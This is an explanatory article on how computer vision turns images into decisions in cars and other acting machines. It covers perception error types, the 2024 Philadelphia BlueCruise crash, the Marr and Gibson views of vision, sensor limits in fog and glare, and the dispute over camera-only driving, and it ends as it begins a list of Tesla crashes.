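# Computer vision: how images become descriptions and decisions, and which errors matter when a system acts on them

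## What computer vision does between the camera and the action

Computer vision is the field of computer science and engineering that gets information out of images. The standard definition covers methods for acquiring, processing, analysing and understanding digital images to produce numerical or symbolic information, for example in the form of decisions. The distance to the car ahead is numerical information, the word "car" is symbolic, and "brake now" is a decision. Nayar (2022), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes the goal more simply as building machines that can see. Szeliski, in a standard textbook, presents the field as the inverse of computer graphics, because it tries to recover a description of a world from one or more pictures instead of making a picture from a description.

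Computer vision turns images into statements about the world or actions by a machine, whereas the neighbouring field of image processing turns them into other images, such as sharper ones. The images can be photographs, video, medical scans or distance measurements from laser scanners. Researchers disagree about when a system "understands" an image. A working engineer would say it does when it has turned the image into a description good enough to support the right action. In a machine that acts, engineers call the part that produces this description "perception".

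### Pixels, networks and labels

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each cell, or pixel, has a number that records how much light reached that spot, commonly on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Colour images have three numbers per pixel. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 256^10,000 different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No programmer can list the ones that contain a car, so current systems learn from examples.

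The part of the system that learns is almost always a neural network, a mathematical function that turns pixels into an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. Duke University's *Basics of Machine Learning* writes it as v = h(x; w), where x is the image, v is the answer and w is a list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's answers fit the training data, a collection of examples whose right answers are already known. The right answer for each example is called its label, which can be the word "car", a box drawn around the car, or its distance in metres. Torralba, Isola and Freeman illustrate training in *Foundations of Computer Vision* with a perceptron, one of the simplest networks, which has to separate two kinds of points on a plane. A bad setting of the weights misclassifies seven points, a better one four, and a good one none.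 Most networks that find objects also give each output a confidence score between 0 and 1.

People usually label the pictures by hand, and according to the Duke course, this work is the biggest cost in machine learning. Annotators also disagree, so a project may pay several of them to label the same picture and then take a majority vote. A network trained this way fits what people wrote about the pictures, which closely but not perfectly matches what was in front of the camera.

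### Six steps towards a stopped car

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading north in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system was steering and holding the speed, while the driver was supposed to watch the road. A Hyundai Elantra was stopped in the same lane, just behind a stopped Toyota Prius. The Ford hit the Elantra without braking, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

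The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* in 2026. The report makes it possible to follow one real car through the six steps between a camera and a brake: capture, output, tracking, prediction, decision and action. The NTSB recovered the car's log of the last two seconds before the crash, with five readings a second.

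Image capture worked, at least in part. The Ford had a camera behind the windshield and five radars, three of them behind the front bumper. One second before impact, the car saved a small copy of the camera image, 120 by 160 pixels, in which the investigators could make out a vehicle roughly 100 feet ahead and what looked like a person beside it.

The output step turns such measurements into a statement, for instance "stationary vehicle, 15 metres ahead". The process failed at this step. The log entry for the moment of that picture was "No vehicle", and the camera software never registered a threat. The combined camera and radar software reported the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from radar data alone, and gave it a confidence level of 0 on Ford's scale of 0 to 5.

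Tracking links detections of the same object across successive images, giving the object a history. Two seconds before the crash, the Ford had detected another car, a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the Elantra and was 71 metres ahead and well to the right. By 1.6 seconds before the crash, the Genesis was no longer in the log. History matters especially for stopped cars, because Ford's software treats a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. If a car brakes to a halt in full view, its earlier movement has already shown that it is a car. That evidence is missing for a car that was already stopped when it came into view, and on radar such a car can resemble a bridge support.

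Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. This is easy for a stopped car because it isn't moving. The time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, so at 15 metres and 32 metres per second it is just under half a second. The Genesis was moving at 48 or 49 mph, so the Ford was closing on it at only about 10 metres per second, and the time to collision recorded in the log is 7.3 seconds.

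The system then decides whether to act on what it has detected. The Ford's emergency braking required a confidence level of 5, but the level was 0. The cruise control, a separate function, would not have slowed the car either, because Ford designed it to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford worried that the system would mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for cars and brake unnecessarily in fast traffic. The collision warning had a lower threshold, and the software did request a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

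The last step is action, meaning brakes, steering and throttle, and the car's stopping distance determines how early the other five steps have to finish. That distance is v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a its deceleration. Assuming hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car at 72 mph needs about 65 metres to stop, which it would cover in two seconds at that speed. At 45 mph it needs about 25 metres. If the Ford had braked fully from 15 metres away, it would still have hit the Elantra at more than 60 mph.

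The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond. She had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The NTSB also judged that avoiding a stationary car at night and at highway speed was likely beyond the Ford's collision avoidance systems.

A fully driverless car goes through the same steps with more equipment. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, describes its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into descriptions of objects. Another predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car, and a separate layer then checks those paths.

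### How perception goes wrong

A miss is a failure to report something that is there, as in Philadelphia, where the car drove on at full speed. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there. A car that brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge, for example, risks being hit from behind.

In a wrong-class error, the system finds the object but labels it incorrectly. The harm depends on how later steps use the label. Labeling the Elantra a van would change nothing, because the car should brake for both, but labeling it an overhead sign could be as bad as missing it.

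In a position error, the system identifies an object correctly but misplaces it, perhaps one lane over, or at 90 metres when it is at 60. The car then fails to brake, or brakes too late. Researchers usually measure position errors by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the area they cover together. Many tests accept a detection if its IoU is at least 0.5. If two boxes have the same size and width W, and one is shifted sideways by s, their IoU is (W − s)/(W + s). A box can therefore be off by a third of the object's width and still pass. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that is 60 centimetres, which may be the difference between a car that blocks the lane and one that is clear of it.

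In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) present a toolbox that sorts a detector's mistakes into six types. Four are the errors described above: missed objects, background mistaken for an object, wrong class and wrong position. The other two are detections wrong in both class and position, and duplicate detections of one object. They built it because the usual benchmark score, mean average precision, combines all six into one number, although their importance depends on the job. Someone can correct a tumour's outline by hand once the system has found the tumour, but a slight error in position can make a robot's grip fail.

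Researchers still use the scheme. In *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, Adeniji (2026) applied it to blood smears. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) uses it because the usual metric requires a confidence score for every box, so it couldn't be computed directly for the models being tested.

All six types concern what is in an image. For a machine that moves, the list should also include late detection, where the output is right but leaves too little time to act. At 72 mph, a car travels about 3.2 metres every tenth of a second. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car and says, "Milliseconds really matter." The Ford's log contains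 both a miss lasting at least a second and a subsequent late detection of the same car.

### From a summer project to models that drive

In July 1966 the MIT researcher Seymour Papert proposed in *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) that his laboratory's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system", a task that ended up taking decades. The programs would first divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". They would then describe the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known objects. Papert already recognised that the first two steps were inseparable, because separating an object from its background requires analysing shapes and surfaces.

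For most of that time, researchers chose the features by hand and wrote code to extract them. A feature is a measurement taken from the image that helps tell one thing from another, such as its edges or the direction in which patches move between frames. A comparatively simple learning program then sorted the extracted features into classes. According to Manning's *Deep learning and neural networks*, a deep neural network both finds its own features and classifies with them.

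That approach took over from 2012, when large sets of labelled images, graphics processors fast enough to train on them and better network designs came together. Torralba and colleagues recall that when they started writing their textbook in late 2010, they didn't know this change was less than two years away. They also warn against treating 2012 as a clean break, because many early ideas fell out of fashion afterwards and then came back.

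Two later kinds of model matter for machines that act. Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, so a person can ask about a scene in ordinary words. Other models output actions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, trace how driving research moved from separate components for perception, prediction and planning to single networks that map sensor data straight to a path or to steering, throttle and brake. With separate components, errors in one pass to the next. Single networks avoid the hand-built interfaces between components, but they are hard to inspect and sensitive to conditions unlike their training data. The newest designs add a vision-language model, either inside the single network or as a separate, slower model that guides a fast planner.

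Companies disagree about how much of the driving task to give a single network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems of this kind, while Waymo tried the approach and found that it didn't meet the company's safety standard. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and Understanding AI finds the rival designs more similar than the argument suggests. The designs do differ in the evidence available after a mistake. If a network outputs only steering commands, there may be no "No vehicle" entry in the log, and an investigator has to infer from the car's behavior that the system missed a vehicle.

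### Acting without a person in between

Driverless taxis are the most visible case. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver has not, is less conspicuous but will soon be far more common, because a US rule requires it on new light vehicles, most of them from September 2029. In factories, vision systems inspect products and guide robot arms, usually under controlled lighting. Some software agents read a computer screen as an image and click on what they find. Clinics and security firms also use systems whose output can trigger an action before anyone has looked at the image, though the amount of human checking varies a good deal.

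Sometimes the check does little in practice. The Ford in Philadelphia had a second camera pointed at its driver, and for the last five seconds before the crash, that system classed her as attentive with high confidence. An image it saved shows her holding what looks like a phone in line with her view of the road.

When a photo app tags a dog as a cat, the owner can still fix the tag a year later. The same kind of mistake in a moving car must be corrected within a second or two, before its effects become irreversible. Rare faults also matter more when there are many rides. At 51,000 rides a day, a fault that occurs once in a million rides occurs about every three weeks, and every car running the same software has it.

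Regulators respond to such faults without waiting for many injuries. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars drove into work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The state called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market.

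## Deciding what the system must understand about a scene

Every perception system reports some facts about a scene and leaves out the rest, and its designers have to choose which before they train anything. A car's camera software might report vehicles and lane lines but not where a pedestrian is looking or how deep a puddle is. Researchers have argued for decades about how to make that choice, because they disagree about what vision is for. Some think it should produce a description of the world that any later step can use. Others think it should guide behavior, and that producing a full description is mostly wasted effort. One can also set the question aside and judge a system only by whether it gives the right answers about a picture.

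### Vision as a description

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr wrote that to see is "to know what is where by looking". He adds in the opening chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach*, that the description vision produces should be "useful to the viewer and not cluttered with irrelevant information".

Marr argued that fully understanding a process such as vision requires explaining it at three levels. The top level, the computational theory, states what the process computes and why. In his example, a cash register adds because addition fits what people expect of a bill. The order of the goods doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its charge. The middle level covers the representation, such as decimal or binary digits, and the algorithm that works on it. The bottom level is the hardware.

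The levels help separate faults that are easily confused. The cruise control in the Philadelphia crash ignored stationary vehicles because Ford had decided that it should when the car was travelling above 65 mph. That was a top-level choice, which a better detection algorithm or a sharper camera would not have changed.

At the middle level, every representation hides some information. Decimal notation makes it easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten but hard to see that 4,096 is a power of two, while binary does the reverse. Similarly, a box around a pedestrian records the person's position but not the direction of their gaze, which no later component can recover from the box.

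Marr wanted to keep shape and position. He proposed building them up in stages, from edges and blobs in the flat image, to the distance and slant of each visible surface, to a three-dimensional model of the object that doesn't depend on the viewpoint. He drew support from brain-injured patients studied by Elizabeth Warrington. Some had damage on the right side and could recognise a bucket from the side, but denied that it was one when they saw it from above. Others had damage on the left and often couldn't name an object or say what it was for, but could convey that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle. So a brain can recover an object's shape without recognising the object. This would be useful on a road, where a car that detects something solid and a metre high in its lane can brake without identifying it as a sofa or a fridge.

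The best argument for building a description of a scene is that it can serve actions its designers didn't plan for. Critics usually object that it takes too much work to build and contains far more information than any one action needs.

### Vision as a guide to action

In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson began with what an animal can do. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular creature. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on. Gibson's "radical hypothesis" was that perceiving surfaces might already amount to perceiving what they afford, without a separate step to interpret a finished description. *Optic Flow*, a review of this tradition, points out that flies and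 fish probably don't experience appearances as people do but still use their senses to guide their actions, and that the same must be true of machines.

Gibson thought that a moving observer picks up "invariants", properties of the changing light that stay constant because something in the world is constant. Marr replied, "Yes, to be sure, but how?" Finding an invariant is itself a computation, and Marr thought Gibson had badly underestimated its difficulty. The disagreement continues in robotics. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine suggests that robots should use affordances instead of three-dimensional surfaces, while present-day Gibsonians reject the idea that affordances replace surfaces in perception.

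The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the action view furthest, with insect-like robots that had no central model of the world. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a critical reply to Brooks, describes how they worked. Each simple behavior, such as wandering or stopping short, responded directly to a few sensor readings, and fixed wiring determined which behaviors overrode others. A robot that collected drink cans could move its hand whenever the motion in its image stopped and a streak of red appeared. It didn't need to store where the cans were, because it could look again. Brooks opposed a particular kind of model, with "individuated entities, tracked and identified over time", though the history *Intelligence without Representation* quotes him noting that critics often took him to reject representation altogether. The object list in a driverless car is the kind of model he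 opposed.

Simple tests work in the right surroundings. Kirsh imagines a robot that finds doors by looking for a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions. This is enough as long as the robot stays upright and doesn't meet a new kind of door. Engineers would now call the pair of corners a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in familiar cases but isn't what the system is supposed to recognize.

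Kirsh's main objection is that such behavior succeeds only where the surroundings offer enough cues and a locally sensible move has no irreversibly bad consequences later. It fails when a creature has to predict what others will do or prepare for something beyond the range of its senses. Driving involves both, and Kirsh notes that although he often drives home on autopilot, he still has to stop and think about which road to take.

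Dana Ballard's *Animate vision* (1991) makes the more moderate case that a system that can point its camera needs fine detail only where it is looking. A 4,000 by 3,000 image has 12 million pixels, while a coarse view and a detailed window of 400 by 300 pixels each have 240,000 in total, one-fiftieth as many. The risk is that something important lies outside the window. Ballard also argues that such systems can learn efficiently from experience "because errors are rarely fatal".

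That assumption is reasonable for a laboratory robot, and for a fly. In Marr's account, a housefly chases small moving patches with a control system tuned to another fly a few inches away. It sometimes chases a falling leaf or a distant elephant instead, but it has energy to spare. A car that confuses a near object with a far one may not be able to tolerate the error, so before the action view can guide the design of a car, someone has to know which errors the car can survive.

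### Understanding as answering questions

A behavioral account judges a system by its answers and ignores what goes on inside it. Geman, Geman and colleagues devised such a test in *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (2015) and first applied it to photographs of city streets. A program gives the system a series of yes-or-no questions about one photo. The first might be whether there is a person in a certain part of the picture, and the next whether that person is carrying something. Once a second person has been established, another question might be whether the two are talking. The system gets the correct answer after each reply, so an early mistake need not lead to later ones.

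The program chooses questions whose answers are about equally likely to be yes or no, given everything it has asked so far. Otherwise a system could score well by guessing, since most street photos contain a car and very few contain an elephant. When the questions are chosen this way, a system that guesses blindly gets ten in a row right about once in a thousand tries.

The test is attractive because it covers relations between things. As Brown University (2015) explains, "a person entering a building" is more informative than "a person and a building". Stuart Geman, one of the designers, wanted the test to be slightly too hard for the systems of the day because researchers "teach to the test". Vision-language models now routinely answer such questions. Experiments described later, under testing, examine whether they use the image to do so.

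The test has two weaknesses when applied to a machine that acts. Every question counts the same, whether it concerns a hat or a person stepping into the road. A human operator also removes ambiguous questions, such as whether someone is carrying a bag when most of their body is out of sight. A car has no operator to remove ambiguous cases, and it most needs to act correctly when a person is half hidden beside a parked van. *Basic level scene understanding* is surely right that there is "no universal answer" to what understanding a scene means, because so much depends on the task.

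### Why an image never settles the scene

A camera flattens a three-dimensional scene, so many different scenes can produce the same image. In the simplest camera model, an object's height in the image is h = fH/Z, where H is its real height, Z is its distance and f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 2,000, an adult 1.7 metres tall at 100 metres appears 2,000 × 1.7 / 100 = 34 pixels tall, and a child 0.85 metres tall at 50 metres appears the same height, since 2,000 × 0.85 / 50 is also 34.

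The difference matters for braking. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second (67 mph) needs 56 metres to stop. It would stop well short of the adult, but it would hit the child at about 10 metres per second. A sharper camera would show the face and body proportions better, but size still wouldn't distinguish the adult from the child, because both would be 68 pixels tall at twice the resolution.

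Prior knowledge has to close the gap. This means whatever the system takes to be likely before the image arrives. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine it with the image:

P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I)

Here S is a possible scene and I is the image. P(S), the prior, is the probability of the scene before seeing the image. P(I | S), the likelihood, is the probability of getting this image if S is the actual scene. Dividing by P(I), the overall probability of the image, makes the probabilities of all possible scenes add up to 1.

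A height of 34 pixels fits both scenes equally well, so if they are the only candidates, the likelihoods cancel and the probability of each scene is its prior. Suppose adults at 100 metres are 50 times as common on a given road as small children at 50 metres. The probability that the figure is a child is then 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Outside a nursery, where the ratio might be 4 to 1, the probability is 20 percent. Now suppose the figure has a large head for its body, and that this appearance is eight times as common in images of small children as in images of adults. On the first road, the odds of a child rise from 1:50 to 8:50, which makes the probability about 14 percent.

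Most networks don't do this calculation explicitly. Instead, they learn a prior during training, based on what was common in the training data. A network trained mainly on highways will therefore interpret a nursery using the odds it learned from highways.

Engineers can sometimes assume something about the road instead of about people. If the ground is flat and the camera is 1.5 metres above it, the adult's feet appear 30 pixels below the horizon and the child's feet 60 pixels below, so the system can tell them apart. But if the road rises by 75 centimetres over the 50 metres to the child, the child's feet also appear 30 pixels below the horizon.

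Gibson's followers would say that the puzzle comes from treating vision as if it worked from a still photograph. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* argues mathematically that vision becomes a "fully constrained, well-posed problem" given the light that reaches all the viewpoints around an observer.

Simple arithmetic partly supports them. When a camera approaches a stationary object, dividing the object's height in the image by the rate at which it grows gives the time to collision, without knowing the object's size or distance. At 30 metres per second, the adult's image grows by 10.2 pixels a second, and 34/10.2 is 3.3 seconds. The child's grows by 20.4 pixels a second, which gives 1.7 seconds. Flies use a similar cue to land, which they do by reflex when the image expands fast enough. In a tenth of a second, however, the adult's image grows by only one pixel and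 the child's by two, a difference that blur can easily hide. The calculation also assumes that the person is standing still. Radar and lidar narrow the possibilities further by measuring distance directly, but they don't show whether the person is about to step into the road.

### Modular or end-to-end

For an engineer, the old dispute is a choice of architecture. A modular system follows Marr, with one component that produces a description of the scene and another that plans from it. An end-to-end system is closer to Gibson and Brooks, though the match is loose. Brooks wired his robots' behaviors by hand, and a driving network has many internal representations that people can't easily read.

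Modular systems are much easier to inspect because their components produce readable outputs, such as the Ford's "No vehicle" entry. A team can train a single network to output a readable description alongside its steering commands, but nothing guarantees that the steering depends on the description, so the network could list a stopped car in its description and still drive into it.

Separate components are also somewhat easier to test. Engineers can run a perception component over recorded drives and count the stopped cars it misses, because its output doesn't change what the camera recorded next. A steering command would change what the camera sees, so engineers have to test an end-to-end system on a real road or in a simulator that can redraw the view. The planner in a modular system needs the same kind of test, and good scores for every component don't guarantee that the car drives well.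 A detector that finds 99 vehicles out of 100 may be excellent or useless, depending on where the missed vehicle was.

The best argument for the end-to-end design is that separate stages can lose information. Once the Ford's camera software left out a vehicle that was in its image, any later step that relied on that output had no vehicle to brake for. A single network that controls the brakes directly from the pixels could in principle slow down for a faint, doubtful shape. No one knows whether one would have done so in Philadelphia.

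Errors compound in both designs. If perception, prediction and planning are each right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 97 percent of the time. Training the stages together can help because it adjusts them all to improve the final result. In an end-to-end system that learns by copying human drivers, errors can build up over time. The recordings it learns from mostly show cars near the middle of their lanes. At 30 metres per second, a heading error of half a degree moves the car sideways by 26 centimetres every second. After four seconds the car is about a metre off course, where the recordings contain few examples, so the system's next command is likely to be worse.

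Recent experience on the road doesn't decide the matter. Waymo's taxis show that a design with distinct components can carry passengers on a large scale, but they also drove into work zones in 2026, so readable descriptions don't guarantee that a car will treat a closed lane as closed. Waymo's end-to-end attempt was disappointing, but it can't show what Tesla, Wayve or Waabi will achieve.

The designs are also becoming more alike, which makes a compromise practical. A team can let a single network handle most of the driving and still require a readable, separately tested output for the few distinctions where a mistake can't be undone. The planner or a safety check must then use that output.

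### Writing the specification

Somebody still has to write those distinctions down. Kirsh offers a good starting point when he says that sensing should supply enough information to choose between the actions a creature can perform next. If two scenes call for the same action, the system doesn't need to tell them apart. The specification therefore begins with the actions:

1. List what the machine can do, and how far ahead it has to start doing it.
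2. For each pair of actions, write down the facts about the scene that would make one right and the other wrong. Leave out facts that change nothing.
3. Where a fact is a matter of degree, give the value at which the right action changes.
4. Name the evidence that could establish each fact, and the action to take when that evidence is missing.

A driverless car needs to distinguish a puddle from a flooded underpass. If a team labels both "water on the road" and trains a detector on those labels, the detector could be right every time and the car could still drive into a flood. Flooded roads have already led to a recall of driverless cars, which the later section on incidents covers.

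The car can carry on, slow down, steer around the water, or stop and turn back. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. It travels 10 metres during half a second of processing and needs another 50 to stop, so the system has to identify the kind of water from at least 60 metres away.

The depth limit depends on the car. A 1,600-kilogram car floats when it displaces its own weight in water, which is 1.6 cubic metres. If its underside measures 4.5 by 1.8 metres, that volume makes a layer about 20 centimetres deep. With the underside 15 centimetres above the road, the car would float in about 35 centimetres of water if none leaked in, and its tires would lose grip in shallower water. A cautious designer might set the limit at 10 centimetres and keep the car out of flowing water altogether.

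| Scene | Action | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road with a shiny patch | Carry on | The patch shifts or vanishes as the car approaches |
| Wet road, no standing water | Slow down | Spray from other tires, clear lane markings |
| Still water up to 10 cm deep | Steer around it or cross at walking pace | Lane markings visible through the water, kerb standing well clear of it |
| Deeper or flowing water | Stop before the edge and turn back | Water up to other cars' wheel hubs, drifting debris |
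| Standing water of unknown depth | Stop before the edge and turn back | Nothing that indicates depth |

Whether the water came from rain or a burst pipe isn't in the table, because it doesn't change what the car should do.

Depth is the hardest entry, since a camera mostly records the water's surface. The system has to estimate depth from things of known size or height. The hub of a wheel 64 centimetres across is 32 centimetres above the ground, so water that reaches the hub is nearly deep enough to float the car. A map with elevations can also help. If the edge of the water is at 12.4 metres and the lowest point of the road is at 11.9 metres, still water there is 50 centimetres deep, provided the map is accurate and nobody has dug up the road.

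Modular and end-to-end systems can use the same specification. In a modular system, the water's depth and flow become fields in the scene description, with "unknown" as a permitted value. For an end-to-end system, the rows become training and test scenes, and the car passes if it takes the right action. Recordings of human drivers may be a poor guide to that action, because few show deep water and some drivers who meet it go straight through.

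If the car followed the last row and stopped for every puddle it couldn't measure, it would be almost useless in heavy rain. The team then has to return to the evidence column and look for easy-to-measure evidence that rules out deep water. One candidate is the puddle's length. On a road that never slopes by more than 5 percent, still water that extends two metres along the road can be at most 5 centimetres deep, unless there is a pothole under it.

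## Capturing an image that is good enough to act on

The table for flooded roads is useful only if the camera can record the evidence it lists. If glare hides other cars' wheel hubs, the system can't use them to gauge the water's depth. A camera loses a lot of information before any model runs, and later steps can only estimate what is missing.

### What a camera loses

A camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells. During each exposure, light releases electrons in the cells, and the camera converts the number in each cell into a pixel value. A cell's dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest and weakest signals it can record. If a cell can hold 10,000 electrons and the electronics add an error of about 2 electrons, its dynamic range is about 5,000 to 1.

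A dark tunnel with a sunlit road beyond it can exceed the range of brightness that a camera can capture in one exposure. If the camera exposes for the tunnel, the exit becomes a white patch where a white truck has the same pixel values as the sky. If it exposes for the exit, an unlit car inside the tunnel turns black along with the walls. Many car cameras combine long and short exposures to capture both, but a moving object may then appear in two places.

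Darkness also makes images noisier, because light arrives at random. If a cell collects N electrons on average, the number varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Suppose a person's coat reflects 20 percent less light than the wall behind it. By day, the wall might produce 2,500 electrons per cell and the coat 2,000. The noise is about 50 electrons, so the difference is ten times as large. At night, with 25 electrons and 20, the difference is no larger than the noise. The picture looks grainy, and a detector may miss the person or detect a shape in the grain. People close to the camera are easier to find because they cover more pixels, and averaging 100 pixels cuts the noise to a tenth.

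A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. With the focal length of 2,000 pixels used earlier, a car turning at 20 degrees per second shifts the image sideways by about 700 pixels per second. A 1/30-second exposure smears each point over 23 pixels. An adult 100 metres away is only about 10 pixels wide, so the person becomes a faint streak that a detector can easily miss.

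Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so a splash of mud appears as a soft grey patch that stays still while the road moves behind it. The patch can completely hide a distant car. A low sun turns part of the image white and scatters light inside the lens, which brightens everything else. If the scattered light is nine times as bright as the background, contrast falls to a tenth of normal.

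Fog, smoke and dust also reduce contrast, and their effect grows with distance. The particles scatter an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into the camera, so distant objects fade into an even grey. A detector typically gives a fading object lower and lower confidence scores, then stops reporting it.

### The distance budget

A car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) travels 15 metres during half a second of delay. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 30²/(2 × 7), or 64 metres, so the car needs about 79 metres to stop. On a wet road where it can brake only half as hard, it needs about 144 metres.

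In clear air, the number of pixels an object covers limits how far away a detector can find it. Suppose a detector reliably finds people who are at least 25 pixels tall. From h = fH/Z, an adult of 1.7 metres is 25 pixels tall at 2,000 × 1.7 / 25 = 136 metres, which leaves 57 metres to spare on a dry road. A wide-angle lens with half the focal length covers more of the street but finds the same adult only within 68 metres. If the detector also needs 25 pixels for a box half a metre high, it finds the box only within 40 metres, even with the longer lens.

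Fog sets a different limit. The difference in brightness between an object and its background shrinks with distance:

D(Z) = D₀ × e^(−βZ)

D₀ is the difference in clear air, Z is the distance, and β measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, V, as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast is left, so β is about 3/V. A detector that needs 10 percent of D₀ can find an object out to about 0.77 V.

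The table applies both limits to an adult standing in the lane of a car initially travelling at 30 metres per second. The figures are approximate because real detectors become less reliable gradually with distance instead of failing at a fixed point.

| Conditions | Limit | Detection range | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Pixels | 136 m | Stops in time |
| Clear air, wide-angle lens | Pixels | 68 m | 13 m/s |
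| Fog, visibility 200 m | Pixels | 136 m | Stops in time |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | Contrast | 77 m | 6 m/s |
| Fog, visibility 50 m | Contrast | 38 m | 24 m/s |

In the thickest fog, the adult is already about 90 pixels tall when the detector finds them, so a sharper camera would hardly help. Driving more slowly would help, because a car travelling at just under 20 metres per second can stop within 38 metres.

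### What radar and lidar measure

A camera measures the brightness and colour of light from each direction. It is the only one of the three sensors that can read a traffic light or a written sign, but it has to infer distance.

Radar measures distance by timing the echo of radio waves, which are about 4 millimetres long in car radar. It also measures closing speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. Fog barely disturbs the waves because its droplets are far smaller than the wavelength, and sun glare has no effect.

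Radar measures direction poorly because its beam spreads by an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For a 10-centimetre antenna that angle is 0.04 radians, which makes the beam about 3 metres wide at 79 metres, nearly the width of a lane. A stopped car and a signpost beside the road can therefore merge into one echo. The radar can't separate them by speed either, since both are standing still. High-resolution radars narrow the beam by combining many antennas.

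Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of infrared light. A pulse takes about 527 nanoseconds to reach an object 79 metres away and return. At that distance, beams a tenth of a degree apart are 14 centimetres apart, close enough to outline a person. Lidar works in the dark, but fog scatters infrared light about as much as visible light, and the pulse has to cross the fog twice. When visibility is 100 metres, the sensor receives less than 1 percent of the light it would receive from the same object 79 metres away in clear air. Fog also reflects some of the pulse, which can register as objects that aren't there. Very dark or mirror-like surfaces may return almost no light to the sensor.

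### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar. Supporters of combining sensors argue that different kinds fail for different reasons. If a camera misses one stopped car in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100, and the failures are independent, both miss the same car only once in 100,000 cases. The failures are never fully independent, but glare affects only the camera.

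Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that readings from different sensors conflict and that ordinary radar makes the combined readings worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he told the site's editor that "radar actually reduces signal/noise".

He has a point if the rule for combining sensors is crude. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle has the false alarms of both. A car that brakes only when both do has fewer false alarms, but with the miss rates above it would miss 1.1 percent of stopped cars, 11 times as many as with the camera alone. In Philadelphia, the Ford reported the Elantra late, probably from radar alone, and the report got a confidence level of 0.

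A system that combines camera and radar readings works better if it weights each reading according to the conditions, relying more on radar when the camera faces the sun. To do this, it has to detect that the camera is impaired. It must also check that both readings are of the same object, because averaging the distance to a car with the distance to a sign gives a position where there is nothing.

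Musk conceded in the same messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek's editor replied that such radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that point. Electrek also reports that Tesla engineers had tried to talk Musk out of removing radar. Musk's objection to ordinary radar is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to leave out high-resolution radar today.

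Cost is a stronger reason to use only cameras. If additional sensors cost $500 per car, fitting them to 3.2 million cars would cost $1.6 billion, not counting wiring, cleaning or software. Camera-only supporters also point out that people drive with their eyes alone, though people do crash in fog, and careful drivers slow down when they can't see.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. On November 28, 2023, a Model Y using it struck and killed a pedestrian. The technology site Notebookcheck places that crash in Rimrock, Arizona, and lists three more crashes by May 2024, in California, Virginia and Ohio.

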